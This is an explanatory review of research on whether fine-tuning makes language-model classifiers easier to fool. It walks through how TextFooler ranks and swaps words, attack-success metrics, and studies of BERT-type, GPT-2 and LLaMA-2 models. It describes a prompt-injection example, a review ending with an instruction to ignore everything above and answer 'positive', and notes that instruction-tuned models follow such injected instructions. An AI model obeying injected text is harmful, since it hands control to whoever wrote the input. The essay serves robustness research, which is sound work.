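# Does fine-tuning a language model for a task make it easier to fool?

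## What the claim says and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. Developers often adapt such a model to one job, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative or scoring school essays, by training it further on labelled examples. This further training, called fine-tuning, usually makes the model more accurate. Several research groups report that it also makes the model easier to fool with adversarial inputs, which are texts altered or written to make a model give a wrong output. A model's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps giving correct outputs on such inputs. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) treats this as one part of a wider idea of robustness, which also covers typing errors, reworded instructions and data unlike the training data.

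To test the claim, researchers need an attack, a way to count its successes, and a second model for comparison. They have made different choices for each.

### From pretrained model to classifier

A classifier that labels one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative could start from BERT, a model Google released in 2018 with about 110 million weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). In pretraining, Google's researchers hid words in ordinary text and trained the network to predict them. The pretrained model holds a lot of information about how words go together, but it has no output for "positive" or "negative".

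*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to fine-tune a model such as BERT for classification. The developer adds a classification head, a small layer with random starting weights, which takes in the 768 numbers BERT produces to summarise a text. For two labels, the head is a 768 × 2 matrix that turns those numbers into two scores, and the model outputs the label with the higher score. Training on labelled examples, such as reviews, then adjusts the head and all the pretrained weights together.

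LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer weights. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for a chosen weight matrix W. The layer then uses W + BA in place of W. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but if B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, training adjusts only 12,288. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, used LoRA for their models of more than a billion weights because ordinary fine-tuning at that size needs more computing power than many users have.

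Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user gives the model an instruction and the review, the model answers in ordinary words, and a program maps that answer to a label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) calls this set-up a zero-shot classifier. The prompt may also include a few solved examples. Some methods combine prompting with fine-tuning. Raman and colleagues append a phrase such as "This movie is", followed by a blank, to each review, and then fine-tune every weight so that the model fills the blank with a suitable word. Below, "prompted model" means a model that has not been fine-tuned for the task, so theirs counts as a fine-tuned model.

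### Three kinds of adversarial input

Most research on attacking text classifiers uses small edits that are supposed to preserve meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines such an attack as successful if the edit fools the model and meets a set of constraints. These may concern meaning, grammar, overlap with the original and whether a human reader would suspect tampering. Which constraints apply depends on the setting, since a sentence that passes unnoticed in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

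The best-known tool is TextFooler. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who can submit texts and see the labels and confidence scores that come back, but who cannot inspect the model. TextFooler first ranks the words of the review. It deletes each word w in turn from the review X and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label Y falls:

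importance of w = confidence in Y for X − confidence in Y for X without w

If deleting a word flips the label, the word's score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label, which ranks the word higher. TextFooler then drops function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, since swapping them would damage the grammar.

TextFooler then works down the ranking. For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a set of word vectors built to place synonyms close together, keeps those with the same part of speech, and tries each one in the sentence. It compares the sentence before and after each swap using a separate sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, and discards any replacement that changes the vector too much. If any remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that changes the vector least and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the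 replacement that most lowers the attacked model's confidence and moves on to the next word.

One review in the paper reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's label flipped. That classifier was an older type of network, but fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on short film reviews also fell, from 86.0% to 11.5%, with about one word in six changed and an average of 166 queries per review. Ranking the words matters a good deal, since BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues swapped randomly chosen words instead.

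An ordinary user rarely gets 166 free attempts with confidence scores attached, but can try to game a model by guessing which shortcuts it relies on. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to measure. Length is the obvious candidate in essay scoring, and a student could test it by pasting the same essay in twice. In a related case, *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) found that emojis, markdown and structured formatting consistently raised the scores given by LLM judges, which are language models that grade other texts. An automated search produced these edits, but anyone could make them by hand. GPT-5 rated how well the edits preserved meaning on a scale from −1 to 1, giving bullet-point lists 1.000 and edits meant to add authority only 0.717. A better test for gaming is whether a competent human marker would also have given the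 higher mark.

The third kind of attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker places an instruction in the input text. For instance, the last line of a hostile review might tell the model to ignore everything above and answer "positive". This can work because a prompted model receives its task and its data in the same stream of words. A classifier with a head outputs two scores whatever the text contains, and it processes the injected line as more text to classify, which may or may not shift the scores. Combining injection results with synonym-swap results would therefore count against prompted models for a weakness that a classifier with a head cannot have in the same form.

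### Counting an attack's successes

Three measures recur in the studies:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs the model first got right that the attack turns into errors.
- Accuracy under attack (AUA) is the share of all test inputs that the model still gets right after the attack.

Since the attack only removes correct answers, the three fit together:

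AUA = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

For BERT on film reviews, 11.5% = 86.0% × (1 − ASR), which gives an ASR of 86.6%.

ASR and AUA can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model has become easier to fool. Suppose further training raises a classifier's clean accuracy from 80% to 90% and its ASR from 40% to 45%. The counts for 1,000 reviews are as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 800 | 900 |
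| Turned into errors | 320 | 405 |
| Still right after the attack | 480 | 495 |
| AUA | 48% | 49.5% |

The model has become easier to fool per correct answer, but it also gets more reviews right under attack than before. At 90% accuracy, its AUA would fall below the old level only if its ASR passed 46.7%. Turbal and colleagues warn that AUA can improve in this way while robustness declines. In a mild case from their own results, the AUA of a medium-sized GPT-2 rose from 40.8% to 41.0% as its ASR rose from 45.2% to 49.1%. The claim that fine-tuning makes models easier to fool is about ASR, but AUA is more relevant to someone choosing a model that will face attackers.

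ASR can rise without any review becoming easier to flip. In the example, the attack could flip the same 320 of the original 800 reviews, plus 85 of the 100 that the model has newly learned to get right. Those 100 are probably the harder reviews, on which the model's confidence is low and a single swap may be enough to flip them. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the two models on the reviews that both get right.

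The definitions also vary between papers. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) divides successful attacks by the number of inputs first classified correctly, as the formula requires, and *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that this keeps clean accuracy from confounding the result. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) divides by all texts attempted, which gives the same rate only if the attack skips texts the model already gets wrong. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports an "adversarial accuracy" equal to 100 − ASR. If the ASR counts only inputs first classified correctly, BERT would score 13.4% on that measure, not 11.5%. The same paper notes that the result also depends on how many queries the attacker may make, and that there is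 no agreed protocol.

### More susceptible than what?

Researchers cannot compare BERT's ASR before and after fine-tuning. Without a classification head, BERT assigns no sentiment labels, so it has no correct answers for an attack to overturn and its ASR is undefined. Researchers need a different model for comparison, and there are four candidates.

One option is to compare the fine-tuned model with a prompted model. This comparison is closest to a developer's choice between training a classifier and writing instructions for a general model, but it is also the hardest to interpret. If the prompted model is larger, or a different model altogether, its size and pretraining may explain any difference in how easily the two are fooled. A difference in clean accuracy also complicates the comparison, as does an interface that returns words without confidence scores, because TextFooler depends on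 those scores.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with a frozen one gives a better controlled test. The developer leaves the frozen model's pretrained weights unchanged and trains only the head, a procedure known as linear probing. Both models then share the same pretraining and labelled reviews, so any difference in robustness comes from changing the pretrained weights. But the frozen model may well be less accurate, which brings back the problem of unequal clean accuracy.

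Researchers can also compare two models fine-tuned in different ways. Raman and colleagues, for example, fine-tune the same pretrained model on the same data, once with a classification head and once with a fill-in-the-blank prompt, and the two versions have nearly the same clean accuracy. If one version is easier to fool, the method of fine-tuning matters. The comparison can't establish whether fine-tuning itself makes a model easier to fool, because both versions were fine-tuned.

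The last candidate is an earlier fine-tuned version of the same model, or one with a shorter training history. Turbal and colleagues trained one set of models only on 600 examples of the target task, and another set first on 12,000 examples from a related dataset and then on the same 600. This design can show how an extra round of training affects robustness, but not how the first round does.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with a network that was never pretrained measures the effects of pretraining and network design, not whether fine-tuning reduces robustness. Jin and colleagues attacked one such network, a convolutional classifier, and its accuracy on film reviews fell from 78.0% to 2.8%. That is an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.4%, compared with 86.6% for fine-tuned BERT, so BERT was more robust.

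Researchers have to create new adversarial texts for each model they test, because texts built against a fine-tuned model will make almost any other model look robust. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to alter long film reviews until BERT misclassified them. A recurrent network trained on the same task still labelled 85.1% of those reviews correctly, and BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the reviews that had fooled the recurrent network.

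### When the attack changes the right answer

All of these measures assume that the edit does not change the correct label. If it does, a model that changes its answer is right, but the ASR still counts it as fooled. Morris and colleagues found a film review in which TextFooler had replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike", changes that would leave few readers calling it praise.

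Researchers dispute how often this happens. Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved meaning, and the average rating was 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5, below their proposed minimum of 4. When they tightened the similarity limits and added a grammar checker, the ASR fell from over 80% to under 20%. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports that raters at least somewhat agreed that meaning survived in only 24% of TextFooler's individual swaps, seen in context. If swaps were independent, an attack that needs three would be valid with a probability of 0.24³, or 1.4%. Averaging over the number of swaps that attacks actually used, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid. Swaps are not independent, but they argue that treating them as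 independent favors the attack.

That estimate is probably too harsh for a sentiment classifier, because an edit can change a review's meaning without changing its sentiment, as "engineered circumstances" does. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people label short reviews as positive or negative. Across nine attacks, participants correctly labeled 71.9% of altered texts, compared with 88.8% of originals. The figure for TextFooler was 85.9%, not significantly different from the originals, but for two other attacks it was 55.4%, close to guessing. On this evidence, most of TextFooler's successes against sentiment classifiers are real errors, but the same cannot be assumed for other attacks.

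We also can't assume that altered texts keep their meaning in other tasks, where a single word may decide the answer. Raman and colleagues tested yes-or-no questions about a passage, and human accuracy fell from 85% on clean texts to 74% on texts that TextFooler had altered. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate of over 99% by automatic measures. Human raters judged a sample of the altered texts, all from a fact-checking dataset, and found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that some of the spread between studies comes from the raters' instructions and strictness.

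Invalid edits inflate every model's attack success rate (ASR), but not necessarily by the same amount. If a model resists the first few swaps, the attack makes more, and each one could change the right answer. The texts in Raman and colleagues' human study, and 96% of those in Fazla and colleagues', came from attacks on models already trained to resist adversarial inputs. Milder edits may be enough to fool ordinary fine-tuned models, in which case their measured ASR is more accurate than that of the more resistant models.

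## Classifiers attacked before and after further training

Models such as BERT have no attack success rate (ASR) until someone fine-tunes them, so two research groups compared classifiers that share a pretrained model but differ in how much they were fine-tuned. Turbal and colleagues built their own classifiers. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, tested ones that other people had published online. Both groups report that the classifier with more fine-tuning is usually easier to fool.

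### One stage of fine-tuning against two

Turbal and colleagues trained classifiers to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. Each dataset contains equal numbers of examples labelled biased and not biased. The one-stage classifiers trained only on 600 examples from the target dataset, while the two-stage classifiers trained on 12,000 examples from one of the other datasets before training on the same 600. For gender bias, for example, there are three versions of GPT-2: one trained only on gender bias, one trained on political bias first, and one trained on hate speech first. Where the versions fit the 600 examples very differently, the researchers adjusted the length of training to make the fits more similar.

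They did this with ten models, from BERT at 110 million weights to Phi-2 at 2.7 billion, and attacked every classifier with both TextFooler and A2T. Like TextFooler, A2T swaps words for near-synonyms, but it chooses which words to replace using the model's gradients, which show how strongly each word affects the output. An attacker needs access to the model's weights to compute these gradients.

On gender bias, the first stage raised GPT-2's accuracy from 76.3% to 79.1% and its attack success rate (ASR) from 39.7% to 47.8%, averaged over both attacks and both choices of first dataset. The paper's text gives this result for hate speech, but its table gives it for gender bias. On hate speech, GPT-2 hardly changed. On political bias, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT, fell slightly from 68.0% to 67.7%, while its ASR rose from 34.8% to 44.5%.

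Each model has 12 comparisons, from six pairings of first and target dataset with two attacks on each. The table below averages the paper's ASRs over the three target datasets.

| Model | Weights | ASR after one stage | Change with two stages (percentage points) | Comparisons in which ASR rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 46.5% | +6.4 | 11 of 12 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2% | +1.6 | 9 of 12 |
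| RoBERTa | 125 million | 41.5% | +7.6 | 12 of 12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6% | +4.1 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9% | +4.9 | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 40.5% | +4.8 | 11 of 12 |
| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 44.2% | +0.6 | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-2 XL (LoRA) | 1.5 billion | 49.5% | +2.6 | 9 of 12 |
| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 2 billion | 55.9% | +0.6 | 7 of 12 |
| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 2.7 billion | 50.0% | −1.2 | 5 of 12 |

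The attack success rate (ASR) rose in 88 of the 120 comparisons, or 73%. Across models, this share ranged from 100% for RoBERTa to 41.7% for Phi-2. The results were most consistent for hate speech, where the average ASR rose for all ten models, though mostly by small amounts (0.7 to 7.3 points).

The clearest reversals came on political bias, where Phi-2's ASR fell from 59.1% to 51.3% and Gemma's from 67.7% to 58.7%. These two classifiers had the highest starting ASRs in the study. The three with the lowest (RoBERTa, GPT-2 medium and RoBERTa-large, also on political bias) had three of the four largest rises. Chance could produce this pattern, because with only 600 training examples, a one-stage classifier may turn out unusually robust or fragile, and the next classifier will probably be closer to average. But this doesn't explain why the ASR rose by 3.2 points on average.

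The 120 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the paper lists a single one-stage classifier for each model and dataset and compares it with both two-stage versions under both attacks. If that classifier happens to be unusually robust, all four comparisons will show a loss.

The design also doesn't show what caused the rise. The two-stage classifiers had an extra stage of training, but they also saw 12,600 labelled examples instead of 600, most of them from a different task. Training a classifier in one stage on 12,600 examples of the target task would help separate the effect of the amount of training from the effect of changing tasks. Turbal and colleagues suggest forgetting and learned shortcuts as possible causes but don't test either.

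### Was accuracy traded for robustness?

Turbal and colleagues report most changes in relative terms, which can make a small change look large. When they trained GPT-2 on political bias before gender bias, the attack success rate (ASR) against it rose from 16.4% to 29.8% under A2T and from 63.0% to 70.8% under TextFooler. They report these as increases of 82% and 12%, which are 13.4 and 7.8 percentage points. A2T's increase was therefore nearly seven times TextFooler's in relative terms, but less than twice as large in percentage points. TextFooler was still far more successful than A2T against both versions of the model.

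The paper describes the overall pattern as a possible trade-off between performance and robustness. In a trade-off, the developer gets something in return for the loss. The paper's main table has 30 averages, one for each model and target dataset, and they divide as follows:

| | ASR rose | ASR fell |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rose | 18 | 2 |
| Accuracy fell | 7 | 3 |

In the seven cases where accuracy fell, the attack success rate (ASR) also rose, so further training made the classifier worse on both measures. The worst case was RoBERTa on gender bias, where accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.1% and ASR rose from 46.5% to 55.7%.

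Even in the 18 cases that look like a trade-off, the accuracy gain is often too small to be sure of. With a test set of 1,000 texts, the margin of error on an accuracy of about 75% is roughly 2.7 points either way. Only three of the 30 accuracy changes were larger than that, all of them gains on gender bias. The average gain across all 30 was 0.7 points.

There is little evidence that the models traded robustness for accuracy. The correlation between gains in accuracy and rises in attack success rate (ASR) is weak, at about 0.3, and it nearly disappears without the Phi-2 and Gemma results on political bias, where accuracy and ASR both fell. On gender bias, GPT-2 medium had the largest gain in accuracy, 6.3 points, and its ASR rose by only 3.9, while BERT gained one point and its ASR rose by 12.2. The results suggest that a first stage of training on a related task usually reduces robustness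 somewhat and does little for accuracy.

Newly learned texts that are easy to flip don't fully explain the loss of robustness. In 15 of the 18 cases where accuracy and ASR both rose, accuracy under attack fell, which could not happen if the classifier still resisted attack on every text it had resisted before. For GPT-2 on gender bias, correct answers per 1,000 texts rose from 763 to 791 before the attack but fell from 460 to 413 after it. For someone who expects attacks, the two-stage classifier is therefore worse by both ASR and accuracy under attack.

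### Published models from Hugging Face

Turbal and colleagues chose the training sequences themselves, so their results may not reflect what developers do in practice. Qin and colleagues collected 45,688 text classifiers uploaded before 12 January 2024 to Hugging Face, a website where people share trained models. Many of these began as someone else's model. To trace the links, the researchers used a field in which uploaders can name the original, or "upstream", model. Where the field was empty, they had ChatGPT look for a name in the description, and ChatGPT was right for 97 of 100 models that they checked by hand. They built more than 29,000 chains of models, 96% of which contained only two models.

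They then chose ten pairs of upstream and downstream models. Every model in a pair needed declared training data and at least 30 downloads. Adding two popular models gave them 20 models to attack. They ran six attacks on 100 texts from each of four sentiment datasets, made up of film reviews and Amazon product reviews. TextFooler and a similar method, PWWS, swap words. HotFlip and TextBugger mainly alter characters, SCPN rephrases sentences, and the sixth method uses a generative network to produce texts close to the original.

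The average ASR was 52.70%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 78%. The change along each chain is a simple subtraction:

change = downstream ASR − upstream ASR

Both terms are averages over the 24 combinations of attack and dataset, and the result is in percentage points. The change was positive in all eight chains of BERT-type models, meaning the downstream model was easier to fool, and it was more than 30 points in two of them. It was negative in both chains built on Electra, which is pretrained differently.

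The paper gives two averages for the change. The results section reports 16.84 as the mean of the eight BERT chains. The abstract gives 12.60 without a derivation, and the introduction attributes that figure to BERT models as well. The two figures are compatible if 12.60 is the mean of all ten chains. The two Electra chains would then average about −4.4 points ((10 × 12.60 − 8 × 16.84) / 2). That fits the reported direction, but the paper doesn't confirm that 12.60 covers all ten chains.

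### What the chain study compares

Like Turbal and colleagues, Qin and colleagues compare fine-tuned classifiers, the upstream models, with classifiers that have had further fine-tuning. One upstream model, FinBERT, sorts financial text by sentiment, and another detects hate speech in tweets. Some readers may think the paper compares models before and after any fine-tuning, because its wording suggests that.

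A more serious problem is that they attacked every model on sentiment in English reviews, even models trained for other tasks. Going by their names, the downstream models include a detector of harassment in Spanish tweets, a Japanese sentiment classifier and a version of FinBERT that sorts text by environmental, social and governance topics. A model that outputs such topics has no correct answer to give for a film review. The chain from FinBERT to this topic classifier had the largest rise, over 35 points, and the chain ending in the Spanish harassment detector had the second largest.

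This problem is worse because Qin and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the share of all adversarial texts that the model gets wrong, including any it would have got wrong without an attack, and they don't report clean accuracy. Suppose an upstream model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack flips 40 of them. The model gets 50 wrong, so its ASR is 50%. After fine-tuning for another task, it labels only 50 reviews correctly and the attack flips 15, so it gets 65 wrong and its ASR is 65%. But the attack flipped 44% of the correct answers before this fine-tuning and only 30% after it. The higher ASR would suggest that the model had become less robust, when it had become harder to flip and much worse at classifying sentiment.

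The published averages don't show how much of the 16.84 points this explains. It may not explain all of it, since the ASR also rose in a chain where both models, judging by their names, classify the sentiment of reviews. Three of the eight BERT chains start from FinBERT, so an unusually low ASR for that model would make all three downstream models look fragile.

The Electra result rests on even less evidence, only two chains. Qin and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains it. In Electra's pretraining, one network replaces some of the words in a text and a second learns to spot the replacements, which resembles resisting a word-swapping attack. This is plausible, but it would also imply that Electra models are robust before any further fine-tuning, and it doesn't explain why more fine-tuning should help. The chains' tasks could explain the change of direction as easily as the pretraining.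 Neither chain has sentiment as its evident task (one concerns suicide risk, and the other uses Malay and English text), and both are far from the reviews used in the attacks.

The paper nevertheless advises security-conscious users to use BERT-type models as they are and to fine-tune Electra models. The advice about BERT-type models helps only people who have a model that already performs their task, and most people fine-tune because no such model is available.

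### Do attacks carry over to the next model?

A downstream model that keeps most of its upstream model's weights may also keep that model's weaknesses. An attacker could then download the public upstream model, practise on it without limit, and use the resulting attacks against a private classifier built from it.

To test this, Qin and colleagues took the texts for which an attack had fooled the upstream model and counted how many also led to a successful attack on the downstream model. The share is given as 71.3% in the paper's introduction but 78.57% in its results and later discussion. It was above 60% for four of the six attacks, including TextFooler.

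Either figure should be compared with a baseline, because many attacks on the downstream models would have succeeded anyway. The paper reports a success rate of 58.24% when the attacker starts from ordinary texts, so knowing what worked upstream adds about 20 points. Some of those points may have nothing to do with inheritance, because some reviews are ambiguous and easy to flip for any model. A downstream model that mislabels many reviews without an attack would also raise both figures. To isolate inheritance, the researchers would have needed to try the same texts on similar classifiers from unrelated chains.

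Jin and colleagues tested unrelated models and found that only about 12% of the attacks that had fooled a recurrent network also fooled BERT, far below the 78.57% that Qin and colleagues found for related models. The two studies differ in too many ways for the gap to measure how much vulnerability a model inherits. Part of Qin and colleagues' test may also have involved new attacks on the same original texts, which is easier than reusing existing adversarial texts.

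A fine-tuned model can also inherit weaknesses from the pretrained model, depending on the fine-tuning method. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, searched pretrained models for triggers, which are short strings that disrupt a model's predictions when inserted into a text. The triggers still worked after fine-tuning with a fill-in-the-blank prompt, and severely reduced accuracy on the new task. They did not work on conventionally fine-tuned models. A likely reason is that a model fine-tuned with the fill-in-the-blank method still answers by predicting a word, as the pretrained model does, whereas the conventional method adds a new classification head to produce the answer. In a Hugging Face chain, the upstream model is already a classifier, and if the next task uses the same labels, the new model may keep its head.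 The triggers' failure on conventionally fine-tuned models therefore doesn't contradict the high transfer rate between classifiers.

### Model size

Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resilient. Within each model family, further training generally raised ASR less in the larger versions. ASR rose by 6.4 points for BERT and 1.6 for BERT-large, by 7.6 for the smaller RoBERTa and 4.1 for the larger one, and by 4.9 for GPT-2 and 0.6 for GPT-2 large. GPT-2 XL was an exception, with a rise of 2.6 points.

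All three models with more than a billion weights, including GPT-2 XL, used LoRA, while the smaller ones had all their weights trained, so these results can't separate the effect of size from that of training method. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found the same attack success rate with and without LoRA, and a lower rate for larger models. Size is therefore the more likely reason for the smaller losses, but that paper tested different models and only a single stage of training.

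"Resilient" is also a confusing word for these results. The three largest models had the highest ASRs after one stage of training, between 49.5% and 55.9%. Gemma 2B lost little robustness in the second stage but was still the easiest of the ten to fool afterwards. A developer choosing a model would care more about its final ASR than about how much the ASR changed.

Tests on a much wider range of model sizes don't show a dependable benefit. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They gave each model a classification head and trained it on 20,000 examples for three passes. The attacks added a string of meaningless or machine-written tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of the text, and the researchers counted only texts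 the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

On long film reviews, the strongest of these attacks fooled the smallest Pythia almost every time and the 12-billion-weight version less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, though, attacks succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-weight Pythia than against one with 124 million weights. In a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. Robustness varied less with size among the Qwen2.5 models, which had far more pretraining data, and the larger ones were more robust on only some tasks. Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust unless they also have training meant to make them so. Their models all had the same amount of fine-tuning, so the results help show which classifiers are easier to fool, but not whether further training makes a classifier more vulnerable.

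### Larger models with a true "before"

Turbal and colleagues used models that are small by current standards. Later studies of larger models are designed differently, because a large generative model can attempt many tasks before it is fine-tuned for them. This gives researchers an untuned baseline that BERT lacks.

*Decomposed Trust* (2025) makes this comparison with Meta's LLaMA-2 models at 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Fine-tuning often made the models more sensitive to adversarial attacks, which agrees with the studies of smaller classifiers. But the 13-billion-weight models generally lost more accuracy under attack than the 7-billion ones. The paper also found that the Chat versions, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, were generally more vulnerable than the Base versions, despite doing well on normal inputs. It attributes this to the Chat models' tendency to comply with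 instructions, including those in an attack, which is closer to prompt injection than to misreading a synonym.

Code generation gives the opposite result. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) compares untuned models, models fine-tuned on ordinary data and models fine-tuned on perturbed (deliberately altered) data. It measures the share of problems each model solves on the first try, and the percentage by which that share falls when the inputs are perturbed. The untuned models' scores fell most, by 59% for DeepSeek-Coder and 80–89% for the others. Models fine-tuned on ordinary data lost less, and those fine-tuned on perturbed data lost least. Because each drop is measured relative to the model's score on clean inputs, better performance on clean inputs alone can't explain the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

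*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) also reports large gains, but in checking the steps of mathematical solutions. The task requires a model to accept unusual but valid working and to reject errors. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B on another model's explanations raised its accuracy in judging steps in perturbed solutions from 54.1% to 76.9%, and in locating the error from 24.1% to 59.0%. The same method did poorly with Qwen3-14B, but a different form of fine-tuning worked much better for that model. These figures are closer to accuracy under attack than to ASR. Because GPT-OSS 20B located so few errors at first, getting better at the task would raise its scores on perturbed solutions even if the perturbations remained just as disruptive.

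A fixed set of perturbed inputs can also be an easier test than an attack, because it may miss the changes that would hurt a given model most. TextFooler, by contrast, fits its changes to the model it is attacking. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model better at handling common variations but leave it vulnerable to such attacks, or even make it more vulnerable.

Robustness may also rise and then fall within a single training run. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked image classifiers during fine-tuning, using seven methods and five datasets. Robustness rose to about 25% by around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. According to the paper, the model first draws on general features from pretraining, and later gains accuracy by relying on features that predict the label but are easy to disturb. A text classifier with a random head also starts with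 few correct answers that could survive an attack, so its robustness should rise somewhat at first. If text models follow the same curve, comparing an untuned model with a briefly trained one could show a gain in robustness, while comparing two well-trained classifiers, as Turbal and colleagues did, could show a loss.

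## Mathematical arguments for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Researchers studying image classifiers have expressed mathematically the idea that a model can gain accuracy from features that are easy to disturb. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, and the attacker can usually change each number by up to a small amount, written ε (epsilon). Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after the worst change within that limit. It is accuracy under attack (AUA) measured against a perfect attack.

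### Many weak clues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p (say 95%) and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each is only weakly correlated with the label.

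Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A classifier that used only one of them would be right about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average still has a mean 0.03 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. It has the wrong sign only when noise shifts it more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

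Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The shift is tiny compared with each feature's spread, but it moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time, so accuracy falls to 0.1%. A shift of 0.06 cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1.

A classifier can also combine the strong feature with the weak ones. Let z be the sum of the weak features divided by 100, which gives it a mean of 3y and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier outputs the sign of w·x₁ + z, where w is the weight on the strong feature, x₁.

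| Weight w on the strong feature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 4 | 95.8% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 15.1% |
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The first 0.8 points of extra accuracy cost 15 points of accuracy after the shift. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a cleverer classifier cannot escape this. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker's ε is at least 2η, then

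robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

When p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

The proof relies on most attacked examples of one class looking the same as some clean examples of the other. After the attack, an example labelled +1 usually has a strong feature x₁ = +1 and weak features that point to −1. A clean example labelled −1 looks the same when its strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. The classifier has to treat both alike. If it may get only 1% of clean examples wrong, it can answer +1 in at most a fifth of these ambiguous clean cases. It is then right on at most a fifth of the attacked examples that look like them. Those make up 95% of all attacked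 examples, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

More data would not remove the trade-off, because it comes from the data distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for slightly larger η, a standard linear classifier trained for accuracy has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to fool it, gives 95% on both when p is 0.95.

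Real image networks behave similarly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary training gave 92.2% clean accuracy and 0.08% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training gave 86.5% and 57.8%. With few training examples, though, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, and it lowered it only as the training set grew. People who fine-tune language models often have few labelled examples, so accuracy and robustness may not yet conflict for them.

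### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) generalized the toy model in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that maps an input to a number, scaled to average zero. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that f tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. In the example above, the strong feature's average is 0.90, and an attacker can lower it only to 0.84. A weak feature's average is 0.03, and the attacker can lower it to −0.03. Each weak feature is therefore useful but non-robust, and training for accuracy does not discourage a model from using it.

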